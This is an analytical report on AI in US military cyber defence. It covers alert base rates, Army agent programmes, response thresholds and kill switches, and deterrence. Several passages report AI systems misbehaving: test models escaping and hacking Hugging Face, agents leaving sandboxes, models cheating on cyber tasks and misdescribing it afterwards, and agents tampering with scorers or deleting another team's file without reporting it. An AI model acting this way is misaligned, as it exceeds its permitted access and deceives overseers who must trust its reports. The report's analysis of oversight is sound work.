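The Pentagon's 2026 cyber strategy, its first since 2023, is the natural place for officials to say what they expect of AI, but it does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Sutton told Congress in April that her office was writing it, along with an action plan. AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan* reports that she told the Senate hearing the strategy's "singular objective" was to deliver "the most capable, lethal and agile cyber force in the world".

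In June Sutton promised that the strategy would set "a very clear and specific vision" for how AI should support the cyber force, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI* (2026). She also promised a new operational partnership with industry. Three people familiar with the plan expected the strategy in the second week of September, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). The same article describes a contractor's job advertisement that listed about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort in the action plan, without details of any of them.

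On 22 September, Sutton told a conference that the department had to be "an AI-first organization" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). She named data poisoning and weakened guardrails as risks. She also compared AI with the early internet, whose builders had put speed before security, and said that the department would have to think differently about AI. The comparison is odd from an official whose department has declared that "speed wins", but it is useful because her colleagues now complain about the cost of securing the internet afterwards.

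The White House strategy of March 2026 does not fill the gap. It runs to seven pages and lists six priorities, one of which is promoting technology and AI innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* found much "we will" language and very little about the steps that would follow, and noted that much of the implementation plan is classified. Sutton has said in previews of her own document that AI will be prominent in it, but she has not said what share of intrusions AI should catch, how many false alarms are acceptable, or how soon either figure should improve.

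### How many alerts are real

A detector that catches 99% of attacks can still be close to useless on a large network. Ordinary events outnumber attacks so heavily that wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of the ordinary events produces a large number of false alarms.

Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, such as sign-ins and file transfers, and 100 of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

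- True alerts: 99% of 100, which is 99.
- False alarms: 0.1% of 9,999,900, which is about 10,000.
- Share of alerts that are real: 99 out of roughly 10,100, or about 1%.

In general, if *h* is the share of events that are hostile, *r* the share of hostile events the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*rh* ÷ (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

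Half the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. Because *h* is very small, this happens when *f* is about *rh*, which here is 0.99 × 0.00001, or roughly 1 in 100,000. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold to reach that level.

The table keeps the 99% catch rate and varies only the false-alarm rate. For the last column, we assume that an analyst spends five minutes on each alert and works an eight-hour shift.

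| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst shifts needed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | 1 |

Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would free more than 90 analysts. Computer scientists have known this since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a smaller network with even fewer intrusions and also found that the false-alarm rate had to be below 1 in 100,000. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than its ability to recognise an attack.

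AI can help with this, mostly by checking alerts a second time. The detector's 10,100 alerts are about as many as went into the alert filters described earlier. Filter A forwarded 90% of real alerts and about 0.8% of false ones. At the same rates, analysts here would get 89 real alerts and 82 false ones, so a little over half would be real. But the filter would also cause the network to miss ten more events a day.

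That result depends on the filter using information that the detector didn't. The detector has already flagged every event that reaches the filter, so if both programs rely on the same signs, the filter will flag most of the false alarms too. A language model could do better by checking other information, such as whether an officer who signed in at 3 a.m. was on night duty. Each check takes computing time. At a hypothetical 50 cents per alert, checking 10,100 alerts a day would cost about $1.8 million a year for one network. The US Army wants to keep such costs down. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes Project Griffin, an effort to build agents that read the Army's network sensors and respond to attackers. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text, so an agent that reads everything is expensive.

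An intrusion usually produces many events, which gives defenders another advantage that the simple arithmetic leaves out. Suppose the 100 hostile events come from ten intruders who each leave ten traces. A detector with a 50% chance of catching each trace, independently of the others, would still catch at least one from any given intruder 99.9% of the time. A unit could therefore set a much higher threshold for alarms, miss more single events and still find nearly every intruder.

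The assumption of independence is weak, because ten actions by a skilled intruder don't give a detector ten separate chances to notice them. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials say works for the Chinese state, signs in with valid accounts and uses administrative tools already installed on its victims' machines, so all its actions look like routine maintenance. A detector that misses the first action will probably miss the tenth. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported, in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

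Cases like this also make claims about detection difficult to check. Nobody has a complete list of the attacks on a live network, so nobody can say what share of them a detector caught. A figure such as 99% has to come from a test with planted attacks, and it holds for real attacks only as far as they resemble the planted ones. False alarms are easier to count, so a commander who can get only one number from a supplier should probably ask for the number of false alarms per day on the commander's own network.

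### What the tests have measured

The best public test was of a different job, finding flaws in software before an attacker does. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and wrote repairs without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what there was to find. They also penalised inaccurate submissions, which discouraged teams from flagging everything.

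DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. Entrants in the semi-final a year earlier had found 37%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152 on average.

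These figures are impressive, and AI has improved so much since August 2025 that they are better read as a minimum. But the 54 flaws are the combined total for all the systems, so a military unit that bought one system should expect it to find fewer. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The 18 real flaws the systems found can't show which, because nobody knows how many real ones they missed.

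A repair also protects a network only after somebody installs it. In September 2026 Stanton said that decades of delayed maintenance had left the Pentagon's networks in "potential peril" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). Where administrators are years behind on updates, a tool that writes a repair in 45 minutes will mostly add to the backlog of repairs waiting to be installed.

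The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters when assessing Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in spring 2026. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program, while exploiting it means building a working attack from that mistake, which is often much harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

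Exploits are useful to defenders as well, although this result seems to favour attackers, who need a working exploit, while defenders need only know what to repair. A security team with 1,000 suspected flaws can't fix them all at once, but if a model exploits 20 of them, the team knows which to fix first. A working exploit also proves that a flaw is real, so false alarms matter less here than in network monitoring, where most intrusion alerts have no comparable test. This probably explains much of the difference in the evidence, which shows AI making its clearest progress in the part of cyber defence where a computer can check the answer.

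Epoch AI's figure also bears on Sutton's argument about first movers. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend when it appeared in April 2026, other models would catch up by about November on that trend. That lead is useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. US agencies are trying to get such models. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that the agency wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One.

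There is little evidence to report on the job officials talk about most, spotting intruders on military networks. US Army Cyber Command developed Panoptic Junction, a prototype that uses AI to monitor networks continuously. It looks for signs of an adversary by combining information on whether systems comply with security rules, intelligence on known threats and a live stream of network events. This design is sensible because it uses more context than a detector that relies on events alone. The Army does not appear to have published a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for it, and an outsider would need both to place it in the table above.

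The command's more recent tools include NimbusAI and GuardianGPT, which feature in *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), the command's own account of its AI work. Garrett, an Army staff sergeant, writes that the command's "primary weapon is speed" and that commanders need immediate visibility when an intruder gets in. Speed matters and is easy to measure, but it does not show how many intrusions the tools miss.

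The military has fair reason not to disclose how well its detectors perform, because an attacker who knew that a detector misses one kind of behaviour would adopt that behaviour. It could still release a false-alarm rate, or how much a new tool improves on the one it replaced, without telling attackers how to get past it. It could also show the full results to congressional committees in closed session, as it already does with accounts of cyber operations.

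Stanton himself has pointed to an obstacle that better models won't remove. At the November conference, he asked his audience to consider the second- and third-order effects of automating a change to the settings of the networks they ran. By Harper's account, he meant that the military's networks are too complicated and varied for anyone to predict what an automatic change would do. He wants to standardise them first. Even with a very good detector, then, commanders could still be unable to act on its findings at machine speed. Whether they should let it act without approval is a separate question.

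### How a strong defence is supposed to deter

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects from it. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter. A defender can threaten to punish the attacker afterwards, or can use denial, which means making the attack unlikely to succeed. Sutton's "hostile terrain" is an example of denial, and AI is supposed to contribute by catching more intruders sooner.

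In its simplest form, the theory is that an attacker holds back when

chance of success × gain < cost.

Suppose an attacker gains 100 from a successful attack and loses 10 on every attempt, in whatever units the attacker cares about. The attacker will hold back if the chance of success is below 10%. The table shows what happens at different levels of defence, and if AI later reduces the loss per attempt to 2.

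| Chance of success | Expected gain | If an attempt costs 10 | If an attempt costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 20% | 20 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 5% | 5 | Holds back | Attacks |
| 1% | 1 | Holds back | Holds back |

A defence can therefore stop many more attacks without deterring any attackers. Cutting the chance of success from 50% to 20% prevents 30 break-ins in every 100 attempts, but the attacker still expects to gain 20 from each attempt at a cost of 10, and so keeps trying. Officials who say that AI will both stop and deter attacks are making two claims, and the first can be true without the second.

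AI also affects both sides of the inequality. It lowers an attack's chance of success when defenders use it, but when attackers use it, it lowers the cost of attacking and may raise the chance of success again. If the cost falls to a fifth of what it was, the chance of success must also fall to a fifth, from 10% to 2%, to offset this.

Cheap attempts are also easier to repeat. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting in at least once. Those 14 attempts cost 140 in total if each costs 10, which is more than the prize is worth, but only 28 if each costs 2. Sutton's testimony gives some reason to think costs are falling, since she described criminals leasing ready-made ransomware and using AI to automate malware and choose victims.

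The threat of punishment can make up for a defence that is slightly too weak to deter an attack on its own. Suppose the attacker in the example, with a 5% chance of success and a cost of 2, also expects a 10% chance of losing 50 to retaliation. Its expected cost rises by 5 to 7, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Sutton's argument for combining defence with offensive power is therefore coherent, but it is less clear whether the United States has enough offensive capacity to make the threat believable. According to Otto, Sutton said in September that "the demand far exceeds the supply" for cyber operations. In a critique of the March strategy, the Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether Cyber Command can support a war while also running the separate disruption campaigns that the White House wants.

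### Has anyone been deterred?

Sutton's own testimony is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the theory. She said that Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two groups sponsored by the Chinese state, persist even after discovery, and that their operations exemplify "the undeterred nature of China's state-sponsored intent". She also said that Iran was keeping up a range of simultaneous operations despite US and Israeli military attacks. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

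These cases show that US policy as a whole has not stopped determined adversaries from trying, but they are a poor test of AI in particular. Many of the targets were private companies, such as utilities and cryptocurrency exchanges, which the military does not defend and whose security varies widely. China might be less willing to attack a well-defended military network than a small water company. If so, the attacks that make the news would mostly be on targets where nobody had properly tried deterrence by denial.

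Sutton's best example of strong defences working is Ukraine. She said that improved defences, with American and private help, had mitigated some of the most destructive Russian attacks on the country's infrastructure. This is evidence that defence works, at least when many capable organisations help, but not that it deters, because Russia kept attacking and Sutton added that the threat "remains potent".

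Deterrence is hard to observe because an attack that nobody launched leaves no trace. A fall in successful break-ins wouldn't prove deterrence, since better detection would produce the same fall even if attackers tried as hard as ever. A fall in attempts against a newly strengthened network, while attempts against similar but weaker networks held steady, would be more persuasive. Even that might mean only that attackers had moved from a strong target, such as the Pentagon, to a weaker one, such as a hospital. Intercepted messages in which hackers decided that a target was no longer worth the trouble would be better evidence. Intelligence agencies may have such messages, but officials have not publicly offered any to show that AI defences deter attacks.

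Critics have also doubted whether denial can deter in cyberspace even in principle. One problem is secrecy, because attackers act on what they believe their chance of success to be. If a new detector cuts that chance from 50% to 5% but nobody outside knows, an attacker still expects a 50% chance and goes ahead. Yet a military that explains how its detector works helps attackers to evade it. The usual reply is that attackers learn by failing, and that a defender can advertise results without revealing methods. This is reasonable for attackers who try often, but it works less well for the rare, destructive attack that a government most wants to prevent, because an enemy planning one will not have a long record of failures to learn from.

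Attribution, the problem of working out who carried out an attack, is a more familiar objection to deterrence in cyberspace. It mainly weakens threats of punishment, since a government can't credibly threaten an attacker it may never identify. It is much less of a problem for denial, because a locked account or an isolated machine stops an intruder whoever it is. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye treated denial as one of four ways to prevent harm, alongside punishment, economic ties and norms. He argued that governments should compare cyber attacks with crime, which they deter imperfectly, rather than with nuclear war, where a single failure is a catastrophe. By that standard, a defence that deters only some attacks is still worth having.

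Spying is the hardest to deter. Most states spy on one another and expect others to do so. A spy who fails to get into a military network usually loses little beyond some time and a few tools, while the secrets inside may be worth a great deal. No plausible detector will make the expected gain smaller than that loss. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett went further in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argued that adversaries in cyberspace are in constant contact, so a state should keep contesting their operations instead of relying on threats to deter them.

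Pentagon strategy has since moved partly in this direction. The 2023 cyber strategy embraced "defend forward", which means confronting attackers close to where their operations begin. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, Erica Lonergan traces the White House's offensive emphasis in 2026 to a shift that began in Trump's first term. Supporters of denial can answer that it still reduces what spies steal, and that it might deter sabotage even if it can't deter spying. But spying and sabotage look alike until a late stage. Sutton said China was placing disruptive capabilities inside critical infrastructure to prepare for a possible conflict, and doing this takes much the same intrusion as reading someone's files.

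AI complicates deterrence in a way the older debate did not have to consider, because an intrusion may now happen without anyone deciding to attack. In 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reportedly got out of control and broke into a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stanton called the incident "eye-opening" and told Harper that it doesn't matter to a defender whether such an intrusion is intentional, because the defences are the same. He is right about the defences, but deterrence needs somebody who weighs the gain against the cost and decides not to attack. As far as is publicly known, nobody made any decision to attack Hugging Face.

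## When may an AI agent act by itself on a military network?

The US Army put AI agents to work on its own network in 2026. Under Army rules, an agent may do a task alone once people have watched it do the task and a board has agreed. In October, however, the general in charge said that people were still overseeing all of the work. The Army is also buying a system that would respond to attacks automatically when its confidence is high enough. How high that should be depends largely on how much harm a wrong response would do, which varies greatly from one machine to another.

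### Task Force Lexington

In August 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, revealed that he had a group working only on AI. The command had set up Task Force Lexington in April with eight to ten civilians and service members, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In about 45 days they had trained agents that imitated how human staff worked. The task force does some clerical work, such as helping with situation reports, and also builds agents that hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's network.

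Each agent goes through much the same stages as a new staff member. Eubank described the early stages in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* and the rest in October.

1. The task force gives the agent a work role that people already hold, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion).
2. It trains the agent to the same standard as a person in that role. The agent even has a job qualification record.
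3. The agent practises in a sandbox, a closed test environment where its mistakes cannot damage real systems.
4. It works on the Army's part of the network while people check what it does. When it makes a mistake, they teach it the right method and it retrains.
5. A governance board inside the command decides, task by task, whether the agent may work unsupervised.

By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and an agentic red team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Eubank said the command began with guardrails based on what people had learned about running networks, and that the question was how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

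*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that he also said "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Strictly, a human in the loop has to approve an action before the system takes it. A human "on the loop" watches and can step in, but the system does not wait for approval. Eubank had used both phrases in August, and Ceder's article says that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. An agent can do a great deal between check-ins, so a person probably doesn't approve every step. More likely, people approve the tasks and review the results.

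Daily check-ins are a reasonable way to supervise an agent that reads logs, because reading a log changes nothing on the network. They are too infrequent for an agent that isolates machines, because a commander could lose a server and the agent's supervisors might not find out until the next day. In August Eubank said that people remained responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". This suggests that agents do not yet take the more dangerous actions alone, but he did not list the actions that count as risky.

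### What the Army has published about results

Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and he credited the command's "tight framework". The command does not appear to have published what outsiders would need to check his claim, such as how many tasks the agents had done or what would count as straying.

A clean record is weak evidence if it covers only a few tasks. If an agent strays on a fixed share *s* of its tasks, independently each time, the chance that it does *n* tasks without straying is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest rate that reasonably fits a clean record.

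| Tasks completed without straying | Highest rate of straying that reasonably fits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

An agent that completes 1,000 tasks without straying could still stray 30 times in the next 10,000. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that summarises logs.

An agent's clean record is also only meaningful if somebody would have noticed it breaking the rules. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of whether AI models would take banned shortcuts on cyber tasks. All five frontier models tested did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive.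 Whether or not it did, Eubank's staff could not rely on an agent's own account of what it had done. They would need logs that the agent cannot edit, and people or software to read them.

Ceder reports that he also said an agent could finish in two days a job that took an analytics support officer six months. This is quite believable for a job such as searching old records, which computers do much faster than people. But the command does not appear to have said what the work was, whether the result was as good as the officer's, or how long people spent checking it.

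Checking the agent's work could cancel much of the gain in speed. If checking six months of work, or about 130 working days, takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a person needs 13 days to review what the agent produced in two. The command can then let the agent sit idle, check only a sample, or stop checking. Each may be sensible for some tasks, but an agent 65 times as fast as a person puts the command under constant pressure to stop checking.

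The command has been willing to publish results for at least one other tool. It reported in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* that a prototype that automatically directs monitoring tools to particular areas had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. A commander would also want to know how many false alarms it raised. A count of the task force's supervised tasks and corrected mistakes would probably help an attacker no more than the 87% figure does.

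### Project Griffin and IRON

Task Force Lexington trains agents for many jobs, while Project Griffin, a separate Army effort, focuses on the last step of network defence, the response. Project Griffin came out of an exercise in spring 2026, when the Army brought 14 or 15 technology companies (reports differ) to the Pentagon and asked them how to respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. Eubank told reporters that what he had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

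The exercise produced about 20 ideas, from which the Army chose three. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, listed them in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The first, Griffin, is meant to automate the response to attacks. The second would let Panoptic Junction, the Army's existing monitoring tool, act on the threats it finds. The third would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors.

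In August the Army asked industry for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces much of the request. IRON would take in alerts from many sensors in near real time and separate real threats from false positives. When suspicious behaviour passed a set threshold, IRON would act through security tools the Army already runs, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic. The possible commands cover seven functions, from setting temporary firewall blocks to repairing software flaws, according to DefenseScoop.

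The Army wants four controls on all this:

- Administrators can set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds", which determine how strongly IRON may respond at each level of confidence.
- IRON keeps a complete audit trail by opening or updating a service ticket for every action. This lets people reconstruct what happened, although somebody still has to work out whether the action was right.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds.
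- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have already triggered.

The kill switch works on pending actions, so it helps only if an action stays pending long enough for a person to press the switch. If IRON isolates a server one second after an alert, nobody will be able to press it in time. The Army could make IRON wait a minute before its most drastic actions, but the intruder would also have that minute to act, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the machine.

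Officials have been less clear about whether a person must approve a response. The request calls for an "autonomous, Agentic AI-driven system" that acts automatically. Pugh described agents that would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged policy and legal questions. These descriptions could both be true if the Army buys a system that can act alone but has a person approve its responses at first. In that case, switching to full autonomy later may take little more than a change of settings, so it matters who controls them.

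In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called one of these cases a "reality check", but he still wants the Army to respond at machine speed.

Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported in late October that the Army had cut more than 100 proposals to ten and then chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. The awards are worth a combined $2.6 million, which is small for a military contract and suits a pilot. World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. Neither winning company has yet shown publicly that its system can do what the request describes, and an award does not replace the formal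 approval a system needs before it runs on a military network.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an alert suggests that an intruder has taken over a machine, and this is true with probability *p*. IRON can isolate the machine or leave it alone. Isolating a machine that nobody has attacked does harm *C*. Missing a real attack does *L* more harm than responding correctly.

- If IRON acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C*.
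- If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected harm is *pL*.

Acting is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, and this simplifies to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which depends only on how the two kinds of harm compare. The same agent with the same evidence should therefore act on one machine and hold back on another.

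For example, isolating an office computer does 1 unit of harm, because someone loses an hour's work. An unstopped attack on it does 20, because the intruder can use the computer to reach others. On a server that is directing fuel and ammunition to units in the middle of an operation, an unstopped attack does 100, but isolating the server does 80, because deliveries halt whether or not the alert was real.

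| | Office computer | Logistics server in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from isolating a healthy machine (*C*) | 1 | 80 |
| Harm from an attack that nobody stops | 20 | 100 |
| Extra harm from missing an attack (*L*) | 20 − 1 = 19 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Threshold, *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*) | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |

A missed attack on such an important server has an *L* of only 20 because responding to a real attack on it is also very expensive.

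At 50% confidence, isolating the office computer has an expected harm of 0.5, compared with 9.5 for leaving it alone, so IRON should act. For the server, the expected harm is 40 for isolating it and 10 for waiting. Here IRON should call a person, who may be able to find out more before choosing.

The low threshold for office computers means accepting a lot of mistakes. If an agent isolated all 100 office computers flagged by filter A, it would do 82 units of harm by isolating the 82 healthy ones and prevent 18 × 19 = 342 units by isolating the 18 compromised ones. If the 100 machines were logistics servers in use, it would do 6,560 units of harm and prevent 360. An agent can therefore be worth having on an office network even if it is wrong most of the time, but being right three times out of four is not enough for it to isolate a logistics server in use by itself.

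An undo function lowers the threshold because it makes a wrong response less harmful. If administrators can reconnect a wrongly isolated server within minutes, *C* might fall from 80 to 20. *L* stays at 20, since nobody would undo a correct response. The threshold then drops from 80% to 20 ÷ (20 + 20), or 50%.

This works only when people notice the mistake quickly. If they catch half of the wrong isolations in time and the others do the full 80 units of harm, *C* averages 50 and the threshold is 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%, so most of the benefit is lost. Spending money on prompt alerts to operators when IRON cuts off their server may therefore do as much for safe autonomy as a better model would.

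Some harm also cannot be undone. IRON can lift a firewall block, but by then the block may have held up a fuel order and delayed a convoy. The Army also has many old systems, which may not restart cleanly. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* lists mixed networks, legacy systems and uneven modernisation among the problems the spring exercise was meant to address.

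The thresholds also need to change with events. Once the operation is over and the deliveries are complete, isolating the logistics server might do 5 units of harm instead of 80. If an unstopped attack would still do 100, *L* rises to 95 and the threshold falls to 5%, the same as for the office computer. An administrator who set the threshold at 80% during the operation and forgot about it would leave the server badly defended afterwards. The administrators who control the settings may not know which servers matter at a given time, so someone has to make sure they hear it from the commander, who may not know the settings exist.

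The calculation has two weaknesses. First, it needs a probability, and an AI system's confidence score may not be one. Suppose IRON reports 90% confidence for a group of alerts of which only 60% turn out to be real. It would isolate the logistics server, because 90% is above the threshold of 80%. But the true expected harm of isolating would be 0.4 × 80 = 32, against 0.6 × 20 = 12 for waiting. Testers can check for this problem by counting how many past alerts with a score of about 90% were real. They would have to repeat the count whenever attackers changed their methods, because a score that was accurate for last year's attacks may be badly wrong for this year's.

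The formula's other weakness is that it treats each machine separately. Losing one office computer is a nuisance, but losing 1,000 at once shuts down a headquarters, which is far more than 1,000 times as harmful. An enemy who understood this might fake signs of intrusion so that the Army disconnected its own machines. Limiting how many machines IRON can isolate in an hour without a person's approval would deal with much of this problem. There is no such limit in the published descriptions of IRON, though administrators might be able to add one.

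### Is an agent like a new recruit?

In October Eubank said that the command treated each agent "just like a human operator", and that the agents were "only allowed to do so much" because they were still basic. Armies have long experience of giving dangerous equipment to inexperienced people. They limit a recruit's duties and watch the results before adding more. This method also suits agents, because it does not require anyone to understand how the model works inside, and it ties an agent's freedom to its performance on a particular task, which is roughly what calibrated trust means.

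The analogy between an agent and a recruit fails when the command makes copies of the agent. Suppose 100 recruits each look after one server, and each has a 1% chance per day of mistaking a routine event for an attack and isolating the server. If their mistakes are independent, the force loses about one server a day, and the recruits' supervisors soon notice the problem.

If 100 copies of one agent replaced the recruits and the event reached them all on the same day, every copy would misread it if one did. The average would still be one server a day, but all 100 servers would go down on one day, after 99 days with none down.

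This affects the evidence as well as the damage. In a 30-day trial, the chance that the 100 recruits make no mistakes is practically zero. For the 100 copies, it is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A board reviewing the copies' trial would most likely see 3,000 server-days without a mistake and approve the agent, even though it had only 30 independent observations. This is an extreme case, because real copies will differ somewhat: their networks differ, and a model's output can vary from run to run. But a board that counts every copy's work as separate evidence will always overestimate how much it knows. Using agents built on different models would help, but each would need to be trained and checked.

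Agents also change in ways that recruits don't. An agent that qualified in June may be running on a new model by September, while its qualification record still describes the old one. Even the retraining that Eubank describes raises this problem, because correcting a model's behaviour on one task can alter its behaviour on others.

The best recent illustration comes from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figures, published in December 2026, give the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted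 a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
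| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. An organisation that moved from the older model to the newer one would have gained a more honest agent, but it could not have predicted this from the older model's record, and another update might make the agent less honest. Gray Swan's estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance.

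AI companies often compare their models to entry-level employees. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* points out that cheating would get many employees in trouble. Armies supervise people partly through the threat of punishment, which a recruit would face for marking 500 alerts as harmless without reading them. Developers can train a model not to cheat, and the top of Gray Swan's table suggests that some have become good at it. But a command can't count on the fear of punishment to deter an AI agent.

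The 500 unread alerts are also the kind of cheating a network defender should fear most, because on a chart they would look like very fast work. An agent with a target for clearing a backlog can meet it by clearing alerts without reading them. Anyone who hears that an agent did six months' work in two days should therefore ask to see a sample of the work.

Gray Swan did not test the Army's agents, so its figures may be a poor guide to how they behave. Some of its scenarios probably give an agent more opportunity to cheat than normal work does, so the rates on a real network could be lower. Eubank also said in August that his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, citing the cost of tokens and a lack of governance. He differs somewhat from Sutton, who wants the department to adopt such models quickly. Avoiding them gives the command more control over when its models change,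 but doesn't necessarily make its agents more honest. The command does not appear to have named the models it uses. One obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The four that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

With differences this large, permission for "an AI agent" to isolate office computers is too broad. The board would do better to approve one version of one agent for one task, and to withdraw the approval when the model changes. But if each approval takes three months of supervised work and a new model arrives every three months, no agent would ever work alone. The command could avoid this by saving its past incidents and testing each new version on all of them overnight in the sandbox.

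## How are military AI systems tested and approved?

Before an AI tool runs on a US military network, its developer, government testers and a friendly team acting as attackers should all have tested it, and an official must have accepted the risk of using it. These tests can give good evidence about the version tested. They give much weaker evidence about how the tool will perform against an enemy who chooses its inputs, and the results go out of date when the supplier replaces the model. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has shrunk the office that oversees realistic testing and has pushed for quicker approvals. Congress has ordered a standard way of assessing AI models, which is not due until June 2027.

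### From a requirement to a working tool

Suppose a company offers the Army a tool that reads security alerts and isolates any office laptop that an intruder appears to have taken over. Two manuals would govern most of its tests. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) sets out cyber tests during development and applies to every system in the department, including prototypes. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers how AI-enabled systems perform in realistic conditions and how well they survive attack. The tool's path would run roughly like this:

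1. Requirement. Officials state what the tool must do in terms that someone can measure, which "detects intrusions quickly" is not. Here they might ask that it miss fewer than 1 in 100 takeovers, that it wrongly isolate a laptop on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless alerts, and that it never touch any machine except an office laptop.
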